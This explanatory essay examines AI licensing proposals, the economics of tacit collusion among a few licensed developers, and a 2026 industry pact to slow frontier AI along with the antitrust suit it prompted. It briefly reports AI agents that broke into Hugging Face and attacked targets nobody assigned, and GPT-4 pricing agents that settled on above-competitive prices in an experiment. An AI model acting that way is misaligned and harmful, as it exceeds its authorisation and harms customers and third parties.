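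The bills' thresholds leave out most start-ups, so Miller has a stronger point about the developers whose models start-ups use. Open-weight models handle more than a third of the text that businesses process with AI, according to Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026). If a license kept developers from publishing such models, a start-up that built its product on one would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic, even if the start-up needed no license itself.

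Companies that help set safety standards could also exclude rivals without raising those rivals' costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share testing protocols. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

### Too important to fail

The American Conservative predicts that the government will protect its AI suppliers from failure as the military and other agencies come to depend on them. Supporters of licensing reply that officials could replace one of four licensees. Replacing a licensee is easier when its model runs a chatbot than when engineers have spent two years building a weapons system around it.

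A company that lenders expect the government to rescue can borrow at a lower interest rate, even if it never needs rescuing. On $30 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves $300 million a year. A newcomer that the government would let fail doesn't get this discount. In a May 2026 report, the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, urged policymakers not to bail out AI companies if the market crashes.

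Licensing would not be the only cause of this problem. The federal government rescued General Motors and Chrysler during the 2008–2009 financial crisis because so many jobs depended on them, although neither held anything like an exclusive license. A license could even help if it required each developer to have a plan to close down without cutting off its customers. Large American banks have had to write such plans since the crisis.

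### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American Conservative compares supporters of AI regulation to "bootleggers and Baptists," a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Some American towns and states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public while helping the bootleggers.

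The bootleggers-and-Baptists idea explains how a rule can attract support for both moral and selfish reasons, but it doesn't show whether the moral reasons are sound. It is more useful for examining the details of a rule. If a town had closed its liquor shops on Sundays and also sent police after the bootleggers that day, the Baptists would have been even happier and the bootleggers would have turned against the law. A legislator could likewise add a license condition that improves safety or competition at the leading AI companies' expense, such as a duty to sell rivals access to their models, and see who stops supporting licensing.

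*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers and that later leaked. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and made it very hard for officials to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Someone who cared only about safety would have little reason to want these provisions. But they would lighten regulation for Anthropic without doing much to keep newcomers out, so they are better evidence of an ordinary wish for weak rules than of a plan to block competition.

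Opponents of regulation have interests too. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, privately told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Such a regulator would oversee Meta.

### The National Recovery Administration

In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that companies with at least 50 employees join trade associations that would coordinate production and prices. The American Conservative compares that threshold to today's thresholds for frontier AI. It also traces the National Recovery Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1933, partly to Swope's plan.

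Under the National Recovery Administration, industries drafted "codes of fair competition," which became law when the president approved them. The codes set minimum wages and maximum hours. Many restricted price cutting, and some limited output. Companies that followed a code were exempt from antitrust law. The president could require licenses in an industry where companies defied the policy, but that power expired after a year and Roosevelt never used it.

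The comparison with the NRA fits an agreement to slow down better than it fits a license. The NRA's cotton textile code limited mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week, and developers who jointly limited the computing they used for training would similarly be restricting production. The MONITOR Act, however, would not limit how many models a company could develop or what it could charge, and each company would apply for approval separately. The NRA was also meant to stop prices from falling, whereas none of the AI bills regulates prices or wages.

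Committees drawn mostly from the regulated industries administered the NRA codes, whereas the SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit the growth of AI capabilities. Under the Act, companies could choose their own limits only if they captured the regulator. The White House accord is more like the NRA in that each company writes its own standards, but it is voluntary and doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

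The NRA's record with small businesses supports the critics. The law forbade codes that oppressed small enterprises, but in 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that many codes did so. The following year the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the code system, partly because Congress had given the president almost no standards for approving codes. An AI law that let developers write binding standards for the whole industry could face the same objection.

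The American Conservative also compares Amodei's plan to railroad regulation. When railroads had to publish their rates, each could see whether another was secretly undercutting an agreed price. Evaluators inside AI companies could similarly reveal whether a company was breaking an agreement to slow down. Inspections would help enforce either a safety agreement or a cartel, so the comparison doesn't show which Amodei wants.

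### What the critics would do instead

Narechania and Sitaraman favor structural separation, which bars a company from owning certain businesses together. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, generally stopped railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake. In AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that depend on it. If the rule covered shareholdings, Microsoft might have to sell its stake in OpenAI (about 27%, according to AI Central), and Amazon its stake in Anthropic. Developers would no longer depend on suppliers that are also their competitors. But they might lose investors who help pay for computing, and a developer that couldn't replace them would fall behind the frontier.

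A milder remedy is a duty of nondiscrimination. A cloud company could still own AI models, but it would have to offer computing to everyone on the same published terms. Narechania and Sitaraman think this is harder to enforce than separation, because officials would have to check how a company treats each customer instead of which businesses it owns.

A duty to serve everyone could conflict with safety if it applied to the models themselves. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure. A strict duty would have required it to offer the model to all customers or to none. The law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but companies could then use safety as an excuse to refuse competitors.

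Narechania and Sitaraman also want governments to provide public computing as an alternative to the dominant cloud companies. They want a proposed American research facility to own its computers, because renting them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft would give those companies more business. Public computing would help researchers and small developers more than companies trying to reach the frontier. Townhall puts this year's data center spending at $700 billion, so a public cloud with 1% of that budget would have $7 billion.

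Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, relies more on existing law, which she argues already covers dangerous or untested products. Narechania and Sitaraman also want vigorous antitrust enforcement, but they consider it too slow and too narrow to be enough. For example, a company that accuses a rival of selling below cost has to show that the rival could later recover its losses.

The antitrust case against Google's advertising business supports their view. The Justice Department sued in January 2023 and won in April 2025. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judge ordered remedies in September 2026 but refused to make Google sell its ad exchange. At the growth rate used earlier, computing for frontier models would have increased about 160-fold between the lawsuit and the remedies.

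Officials may also choose not to sue companies that the government supports. In Fortune (2025), the Yale antitrust scholar Madhavi Singh calls for rigorous enforcement against Stargate, a data center project that includes OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Because the government backs the project, she doubts that federal officials will investigate it. States could act instead, and California will have its own law against monopolization from next year.

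Sacks relies on product liability, under which injured people can sue the maker of a defective product. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, but it is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

Wheeler wants binding standards for everyone who offers AI, with a new federal agency to enforce them. Licensing only the largest developers would do nothing about fraud or discrimination by people who use smaller models. His example of a good standard is the FCC's limit on radio signals from electronic devices, which covered even the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The limit applies to every maker and doesn't dictate how they design their devices.

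But some radio devices need certification before anyone can sell them. If a company has to wait for approval, the certificate is a license by the test given earlier, and any number of companies can hold one. Wheeler's bad experience was with radio frequencies, which are scarce, so officials had to limit how many companies could use them. His experience is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed number of AI licenses than against licensing every company that qualifies.

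Ramzanali and Lenhart also want a new agency, with rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now but think these would leave most of the industry's problems unsolved. They reject Demis Hassabis's proposal that the industry regulate itself through a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Authority enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would have no such laws or supervisor unless Congress created them.

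### Competition rules as license conditions

Goble (2026) notes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that a danger can be real even if the company warning about it would gain from regulation. A restaurant with a clean kitchen gains when inspectors close a dirty one, but its customers are still safer. To show that an AI license is harmful, critics would have to show that its safety benefit is small or that another rule would provide the same benefit with less harm to competition.

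Several of the critics' remedies could provide such a rule within a licensing system. Jayapal's proposed charters would already impose structural separation by requiring companies to choose between AI systems and AI infrastructure. A license could also require equal access, or software connections that let customers switch developers easily. Federal railroad law is a precedent. It has long required railroads to offer service on reasonable terms, and since 1920 it has also generally required them to get federal approval to build new lines.

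License conditions can weaken over time, as Wheeler saw in broadcasting. Congress could write the main ones into the statute so that the agency could not waive them when companies complained.

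## How many licensed firms keep up real rivalry

License conditions can stop companies from shutting one another out, but they can't make companies compete. Three or four licensees that repeatedly face each other in the same market may each earn more if none of them competes hard. In what economists call tacit collusion, competitors hold back without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. Since the companies don't need to communicate, investigators may find nothing illegal.

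The standard theory starts from a game in which companies repeatedly set prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets it out for the European Commission, which has to judge whether a merger would make collusion easier.

### The repeated pricing game

Suppose n companies sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever charges the least. If the companies competed only once, they would undercut each other until the price fell to cost. If they compete every quarter, they can all charge a high price and share the profit, as long as nobody undercuts the others. Let π be the industry's total profit per quarter at the high price.

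A company that holds back earns π/n every quarter. It values a dollar next quarter at δ dollars now, where δ is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Holding back forever is therefore worth

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

A company that cheats lowers its price slightly, takes every customer and earns π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Holding back pays if

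π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π

Dividing both sides by π and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, which is the same as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold for sustaining collusion is 0.50 for two companies, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. It rises with the number of companies because a company with a smaller share has more customers to gain by cutting its price and less to lose in a price war. Market size cancels out, so a richer industry is no more or less prone to collusion.

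Frontier developers probably care enough about the future to pass this test easily. A quarterly δ of 0.95 makes a dollar a year from now worth 81 cents today, which is equivalent to demanding a 23% annual return. Even at that rate, up to 20 companies could sustain collusion, so by this formula alone, no realistic number of licenses would prevent it. But the formula shows only what companies could sustain, and Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory can't predict whether they will manage it. Companies often have trouble noticing that one of them has cheated.

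### How long cheating stays hidden

Developers publish their list prices, but large customers negotiate discounts in private. If the other companies need k quarters to notice a secret price cut, the cheater takes the whole market for all of that time and earns

π × (1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = π(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Holding back is still worth π / (n(1 − δ)), so it pays only if 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

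Firms can hold back together if δᵏ is at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms, δ is the value they place on next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's, and k is the number of quarters it takes to detect cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues derive this condition for two firms, and the same steps work for any number. For four licensees, the threshold is 0.75. If δ is 0.95 and cheating is detected within one quarter, δᵏ is 0.95 and the companies can hold back together. If detection takes six quarters, δᵏ is 0.735, just below the threshold, and each company does better by cheating.

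| Quarters before rivals notice | δᵏ when δ = 0.95 | Most companies that could hold back together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 2 |

Companies also have to tell cheating from bad luck. In another version of the game, two firms see only their own sales and demand sometimes vanishes by chance, so a firm that sells nothing can't know whether its rival undercut it. Their best strategy is to start a price war whenever either firm loses its sales, continue it just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then return to the high price. If demand vanishes 30% of the time, the threshold for two firms rises from 0.50 to at least 0.71. If it vanishes half the time, they can't sustain the high price however patient they are. A frontier developer that loses a bank's business faces similar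 uncertainty, because the bank may have gotten a secret discount elsewhere or preferred the other model.

Safety rules could unintentionally help licensed firms limit competition by removing their doubt about what rivals are doing. Suppose a regulator publishes each licensee's computing use, training schedule and number of large customers soon after each quarter ends. If competitors used to learn these things after six quarters and now learn them after one, four licensees can jointly limit competition when previously they could not.

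Ivaldi and colleagues note that figures for individual companies help colluders more than industry totals do, and that even detailed figures may be useless to them after a long delay. A regulator could therefore collect everything at once but publish commercial figures late, or only as totals. Urgent safety findings could go to the other developers immediately, since a warning about a dangerous flaw doesn't need to mention prices. Data on computing use is harder to handle because it matters for safety but also reveals to competitors how fast a rival is growing.

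### What a license would change

Ivaldi and colleagues examine many conditions that help or hinder collusion. They analyze most of them for two firms, but several of the formulas extend easily to four.

Entry hinders collusion, because a company has less to lose from a price war if a newcomer is likely to push prices down anyway. Suppose there is a chance µ each quarter that an entrant arrives and drives the price to cost for that quarter. The threshold for four companies becomes 3/(4 − µ), which is 0.75 if nobody can enter and 0.86 if µ is 0.5. A license requirement lowers µ, and a cap on the number of licenses lowers it much further. Open-weight models have a similar effect to constant entry, since anyone with rented machines can sell access to them near cost. They trail the frontier by several months, so they hold down the price of older capabilities more than that of the newest ones.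 A license requirement that took them off the market would remove that limit on the licensees' prices.

Growth, by contrast, makes collusion easier to sustain. When demand rises by a fraction g every quarter, future profits are larger and a price war costs more, so the threshold for four companies falls to 0.75/(1 + g), or 0.68 at 10% growth a quarter. Growing markets also usually attract entrants, which is why competition authorities often treat growth as a sign of healthy rivalry. Ivaldi and colleagues expect growth to favor collusion where something keeps newcomers out, such as a patent. A license could also keep them out.

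Companies with unequal costs find it harder to collude. Suppose customers will pay up to $10 for a million tokens, and one developer's cost is $2 while the other's is $4. The cheaper developer has little to fear from a price war, since it can charge just under $4, keep all the customers and still earn almost $2. The threshold for collusion between the two therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A better model has the same effect as a lower cost. Some license conditions would reduce such differences, including the one Hadshar and Davidson suggest, under which a leader would have to sell rivals the weights of a smaller model. That would help the regulator, which learns most by comparing similar companies, but it would also make collusion easier.

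Innovation may be the factor that matters most in AI. If there is a chance ρ each quarter that a breakthrough wipes out the existing companies, the threat of a later price war deters them less. To sustain collusion, four companies need a discount factor of at least 0.75/(1 − ρ). This threshold is 0.83 when ρ is 10% and reaches 1 when ρ is 25%, which makes collusion impossible. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that authorities should worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation. No breakthrough has wiped out the leading AI developers so far, but the best model changes every few months. A limit on the growth of capabilities, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would make sudden breakthroughs rarer. If ρ fell from 25% to 5%, the threshold for four companies would fall from 1 to 0.79, so a rule meant to slow a dangerous race would make it easier to keep prices high.

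Companies that meet in several markets can punish one another in all of them. Suppose two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another. If the markets are separate, the threshold for collusion is 0.50 in the first and 0.67 in the second. If they are linked, a threshold of 0.60 is enough for both, because the two firms can give the third a larger share so it has less reason to undercut them, and can deter each other by threatening to retaliate in the first market. The big AI developers already compete in chatbots, coding tools and access for business customers. Jayapal's charters would reduce this contact by keeping AI developers out of cloud computing, search and social networks.

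Collusion is also easier when firms own shares in their competitors. A company that owns 10% of a competitor loses ten cents for every dollar of profit it takes from that competitor, so a license that banned such shareholdings would make undercutting more attractive.

Large buyers can disrupt collusion by placing fewer and larger orders. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government's bulk purchases of vaccines, which make undercutting on each contract more tempting and delay retaliation. If frontier developers competed mainly for one government-wide contract every three years, δᵏ would be 0.95¹², or 0.54. At that value, three or four companies could not sustain collusion, but two still could. The government would have to take sealed bids and keep the losing ones secret, since an open auction shows every bidder what the others are doing. It would also have to rely on one supplier for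 three years, losing some of the bargaining power it would have with several.

### Where few becomes many

Under the formula, many companies could collude, but evidence from theory, lab experiments and real markets suggests that collusion usually involves no more than about three or four.

Selten's 1973 theoretical paper, *A simple model of imperfect competition*, puts the dividing line at five companies. In the model, companies first decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to join cartel talks. Those that join can set binding limits on their output, and then every company chooses how much to produce. With his numbers scaled so that a monopoly would earn $16 billion, four companies that all join get $4 billion each. If one stays out, the other three still produce as much as all four would have, and the outsider adds half that amount, so the price falls. The outsider sells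 twice as much as it would have inside the cartel, but at half the profit per unit, so it still earns $4 billion and gains nothing by leaving. With five companies, each would get only $3.2 billion inside the cartel, while an outsider would still earn $4 billion, so a company gains by staying out if the others join.

Selten finds that a cartel always forms with two to four companies, about 22% of the time with five and about 1% of the time with six. He assumes that companies can't break an agreement once they make it, so his result covers only their willingness to join. Companies that have to rely on trust should find it harder to collude. Licensing could also change the result, because a fifth company can't profit by staying out if a regulator sets a speed limit for every licensee.

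Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier laboratory experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms, each played by a person who kept what they earned. The players chose how much to produce, and the total determined the price. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the competitive benchmark, the output at which no firm could gain by changing its own production alone. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced that amount or more.

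Short experiments may not give players time to learn to trust each other, and other researchers had found that long games slowly drift toward collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth therefore ran markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs did drift toward collusion, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the benchmark throughout. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists further studies, most with similar results, although one comparison of two firms with three found no significant difference when the players were managers.

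Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, measured how much talking helps firms collude. In their markets, 300 simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest firm if its price was no higher than 100, and production cost nothing. The 168 student participants played in fixed groups for at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a five-in-six chance of taking place. In one phase, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

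| Firms | Average selling price without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.83, so by the formula four firms could have kept the price at 100. Without messages, their price reached only 6. They apparently had no way to agree on a price, and a minute of chat was enough to give them one. Talking raised the price most for groups of four, by 75, because pairs already kept prices fairly high without it. Each figure comes from only six markets, and prices varied a lot across markets with messages, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

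The effect lasted after the messages stopped. Groups of four that could talk only in the first phase still charged an average of 67 in the second, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. If officials brought four licensees together to discuss safety and the discussion strayed into prices, ending the meetings might not bring prices back down.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) argues that companies have less reason to risk an illegal agreement when they can easily collude without communicating. The absence of secret meetings between two licensees would therefore be poor evidence that they were competing.

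A study of real markets found a similar number. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the economists Bresnahan and Reiss counted dentists, druggists, plumbers, tire dealers and other businesses in 202 isolated towns in the western United States, with an average population of 3,740. They could not see profits, so they estimated how many residents a town needs to support each additional business. Suppose a town needs 1,000 people to support one dentist. If two dentists didn't compete, 2,000 people would support both. If competition between them cut the profit per resident in half, the town would need 4,000.

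Profit per resident fell by 40–50% when a second business arrived, except among plumbers. In most trades it fell further with the third, but businesses beyond the fourth had little effect on competition. Dentists and druggists need licenses too, but no law caps their number in a town. These markets also have small fixed costs and only local customers, so they are a rough guide to AI at best.

Competition officials associate tacit collusion with even fewer firms. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission, in its merger decisions, treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two companies of similar size.

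Two licensees would pose a serious risk of weak competition, three could go either way, and four would probably compete unless something helped them coordinate. Three companies are at the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index as of late 2026. A government that wants real rivalry should count the companies that could take each other's customers, which may be fewer than the companies that hold licenses.

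### Software that learns to hold back

People in these experiments found it hard to coordinate without talking, but software may be better at it. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and never communicated, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds, much as the theory of retaliation predicts. With two programs, profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three programs and 56% with four. Four firms run by people who could not exchange messages gained almost nothing, though their market was designed differently.

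The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than any company would accept while losing money. The software's design also matters. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs charged much more competitive prices when they could work out what they would have earned at untried prices.

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without long training. In a 2024 experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices. They instructed the agents to earn long-run profit and did not tell them to collude. The agents quickly settled above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went, and the agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars.

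Evidence from real shops is more limited. A study of German gas stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins did not change if only one adopted pricing software but rose if both did. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software.

If the same holds for better models, the experiments with people may overstate how much four companies would compete. Frontier developers are the businesses best able to hand their pricing to AI agents. A license could require developers to keep records of the instructions they give these agents, and a regulator could rerun the agents in a simulated market to see whether they undercut each other.

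### Prices and releases in 2025 and 2026

The prices of the leading models changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 2 | 8 | Down from 10 and 40 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10 | Same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 25 | Down from 15 and 75 |
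| December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14 | Up from 1.25 and 10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | Down from 10 and 50 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's flagship | 8 | 40 | Down from 10 and 50 |

In 2025 the companies cut prices sharply and charged very different amounts. At the end of that year, Anthropic's flagship model cost nearly three times as much for input as OpenAI's. By the autumn of 2026 the two companies charged the same price, which was higher than either had charged at the end of 2025. Both then cut their prices by a fifth, eight days apart.

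Newer models may cost more to run, which would explain the higher prices but not why they were identical, since two companies with different models and computers are unlikely to have the same costs. Each was presumably watching the other. Both tacit collusion and fierce competition would produce matching prices. Gas stations on opposite corners, for example, may post the same price because either would lose customers by charging a cent more.

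An eight-day response to price cuts makes collusion on list prices possible in theory. With a quarterly δ of 0.95, a company that undercuts its rivals for only eight days gains so little that more than 200 companies could sustain collusion. This reasoning doesn't extend to private discounts or to the number of tokens a model uses. A developer whose model does the same job with half the tokens has halved the price of that job without changing its list price. A regulator would learn more from what large customers pay for a finished task than from list prices.

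The timing of releases looks more clearly like rivalry. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 within 23 days of one another in late 2025, and their three leading models came out within nine days in November 2026. Companies that were quietly holding back would have little reason to respond to each other so quickly. Each may have had a finished model waiting and released it only after a competitor released one, but nobody outside the companies knows when the models were ready. The summer pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence of joint restraint, because both followed security failures.

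Outsiders know least about safety spending, because developers don't publish comparable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling very capable AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. If a public promise is that hard to check, competitors can hardly tell whether a rival spends more or less than they do.

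### Price, speed and safety

The public's interest is different for each kind of rivalry. Customers gain when licensees compete on price, while people who worry about a race would like them to compete less on speed and more on safety. The theory of collusion applies to price, speed and safety, since companies can hold back on anything that costs them money if each can see whether the others do the same.

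The speed of development has been the hardest thing for companies to collude on. Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because companies can't observe one another's projects and results are uncertain and slow to appear. If inspectors reported each licensee's training runs, rivals' projects would be much easier to observe. Large data centers are also easy to see, and chips lose value quickly, so a company that built too much could expect its rivals to respond within a few years. Licensing could therefore help developers slow down together without an explicit agreement.

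Companies can hold back on safety for the same reason. If every licensee does only what the rules require, none of them loses customers by it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Four licensees that could see one another's safety budgets might reach the same result without an explicit agreement.

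A regulator could treat the three kinds of information differently. It could publish the size and dates of training runs quickly, so that licensees could see that their rivals weren't racing ahead. It could keep contracts and discounts confidential, so that no licensee could be sure a rival wasn't undercutting it. It could publish safety test results but not the budgets, so that customers could choose the safer model. It might also reward the best test results with a shorter review. In the earlier MONITOR Act example, cutting a twelve-week review to eight weeks would give the safest developer a month's advantage, which could be worth more than the extra testing costs.

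Cooperation on speed may be difficult to separate from collusion on price in practice. Developers that cooperate on speed gain a new way to punish a company that cuts its prices, because they could start racing again. A common speed limit also makes breakthroughs rarer, and breakthroughs are the main obstacle to price collusion in an innovative industry. A government that slows its licensees down should therefore watch their prices more closely.

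### Signs that licensees have stopped competing

A good test of whether licensees still compete on price is whether the price of a given capability follows its cost. High prices alone would be weak evidence that they don't, because a developer has to charge more than its running costs to recover what it spent on training. Suppose better chips cut the cost of running a certain model from $4 to $2 per million tokens in a year. Competing companies would pass on most of the saving to win customers. If three licensees all still charged $8, and none offered its large customers a discount, they would probably have stopped competing on price. The regulator would need to see their costs and contracts to check this, and it could make disclosing both a condition of the license.

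The arrival of a new licensee is another test of whether the incumbents were competing. If they cut prices by 30% within weeks while their costs stayed the same, they had been charging more than they needed to. If they cut prices below their running costs, they were more likely trying to drive the newcomer out.

Short price wars can also be a sign of collusion. If prices collapse for a few months and then return to the old level with no change in costs, companies may have been punishing suspected cheating before they resumed colluding. Economists have found this pattern in an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. An official who saw only the low prices might mistake them for healthy competition.

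The regulator would judge rivalry in speed by comparing the date each model was ready with its release date. If licensees regularly held finished, approved models until another company released one, they would be holding back together. The same dates help the regulator interpret safety testing. If a company did only the minimum testing and then waited two months to release the model, it had time to test further, and no rival made it hurry.

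## When an agreement to slow down becomes a cartel

American law lets companies hold back as long as each one decides for itself, even if they all expect the others to do the same. In 2026 the leading AI developers began to discuss a pacing agreement, a joint commitment to slow the growth of capabilities until safety work catches up. Four customers sued six days after Amodei published a plan for such an agreement.

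### From an open letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes those words to the companies themselves. The difference matters because the plaintiffs date the coordination from this letter, and an engineer who signs in a private capacity doesn't commit an employer to anything.

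In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody gave them. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that even an extra year or two would let developers greatly reduce the risk.

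His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The limits could cover the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

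Only the second step requires competitors to agree with one another. Amodei wanted the government to mediate their talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Such a waiver would not necessarily cover a limit on training that came out of those conversations, so companies would need further protection to keep to one.

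Altman and Musk supported Amodei the same day. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

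Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption anyway, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as broad. Neither Congress nor the regulators had announced a waiver by early December. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei described the second step differently, with governments and industry governing the pace together under legislation that he outlined.

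### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California on 18 September. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they want to represent all paying subscribers of the four services. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they ask for an injunction and triple damages. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

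Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer, that his rivals' replies accepted it and that Lehane's statement confirmed it. They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

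In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to require minimum ticket prices for later runs of their films and to bar double features. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an illegal conspiracy without meeting. It was enough that each knew the plan depended on joint action and took part.

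Unlike the cinema manager, who had named a price, Amodei named no speed, date or penalty. Neither Altman's nor Musk's reply endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The weeks of work that Lehane confirmed may matter more. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could find out whether the three companies discussed test methods, which is usually lawful, or release dates.

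SpaceXAI was not among the companies Lehane named. It asked the court to separate the claims against it from those against the other companies and tried to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). It is still unresolved whether the companies agreed to anything.

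The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which November's new models and price cuts make harder. Subscribers could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI shelved it after its own security failures.

Even a small loss per customer could lead to large damages. If 30 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the total would be $360 million, and triple damages would bring it to $1.08 billion. Under federal antitrust law, each defendant is liable for the whole amount, and one that pays can't make the others contribute. A company that joined the talks late and did little could owe the full $1.08 billion.

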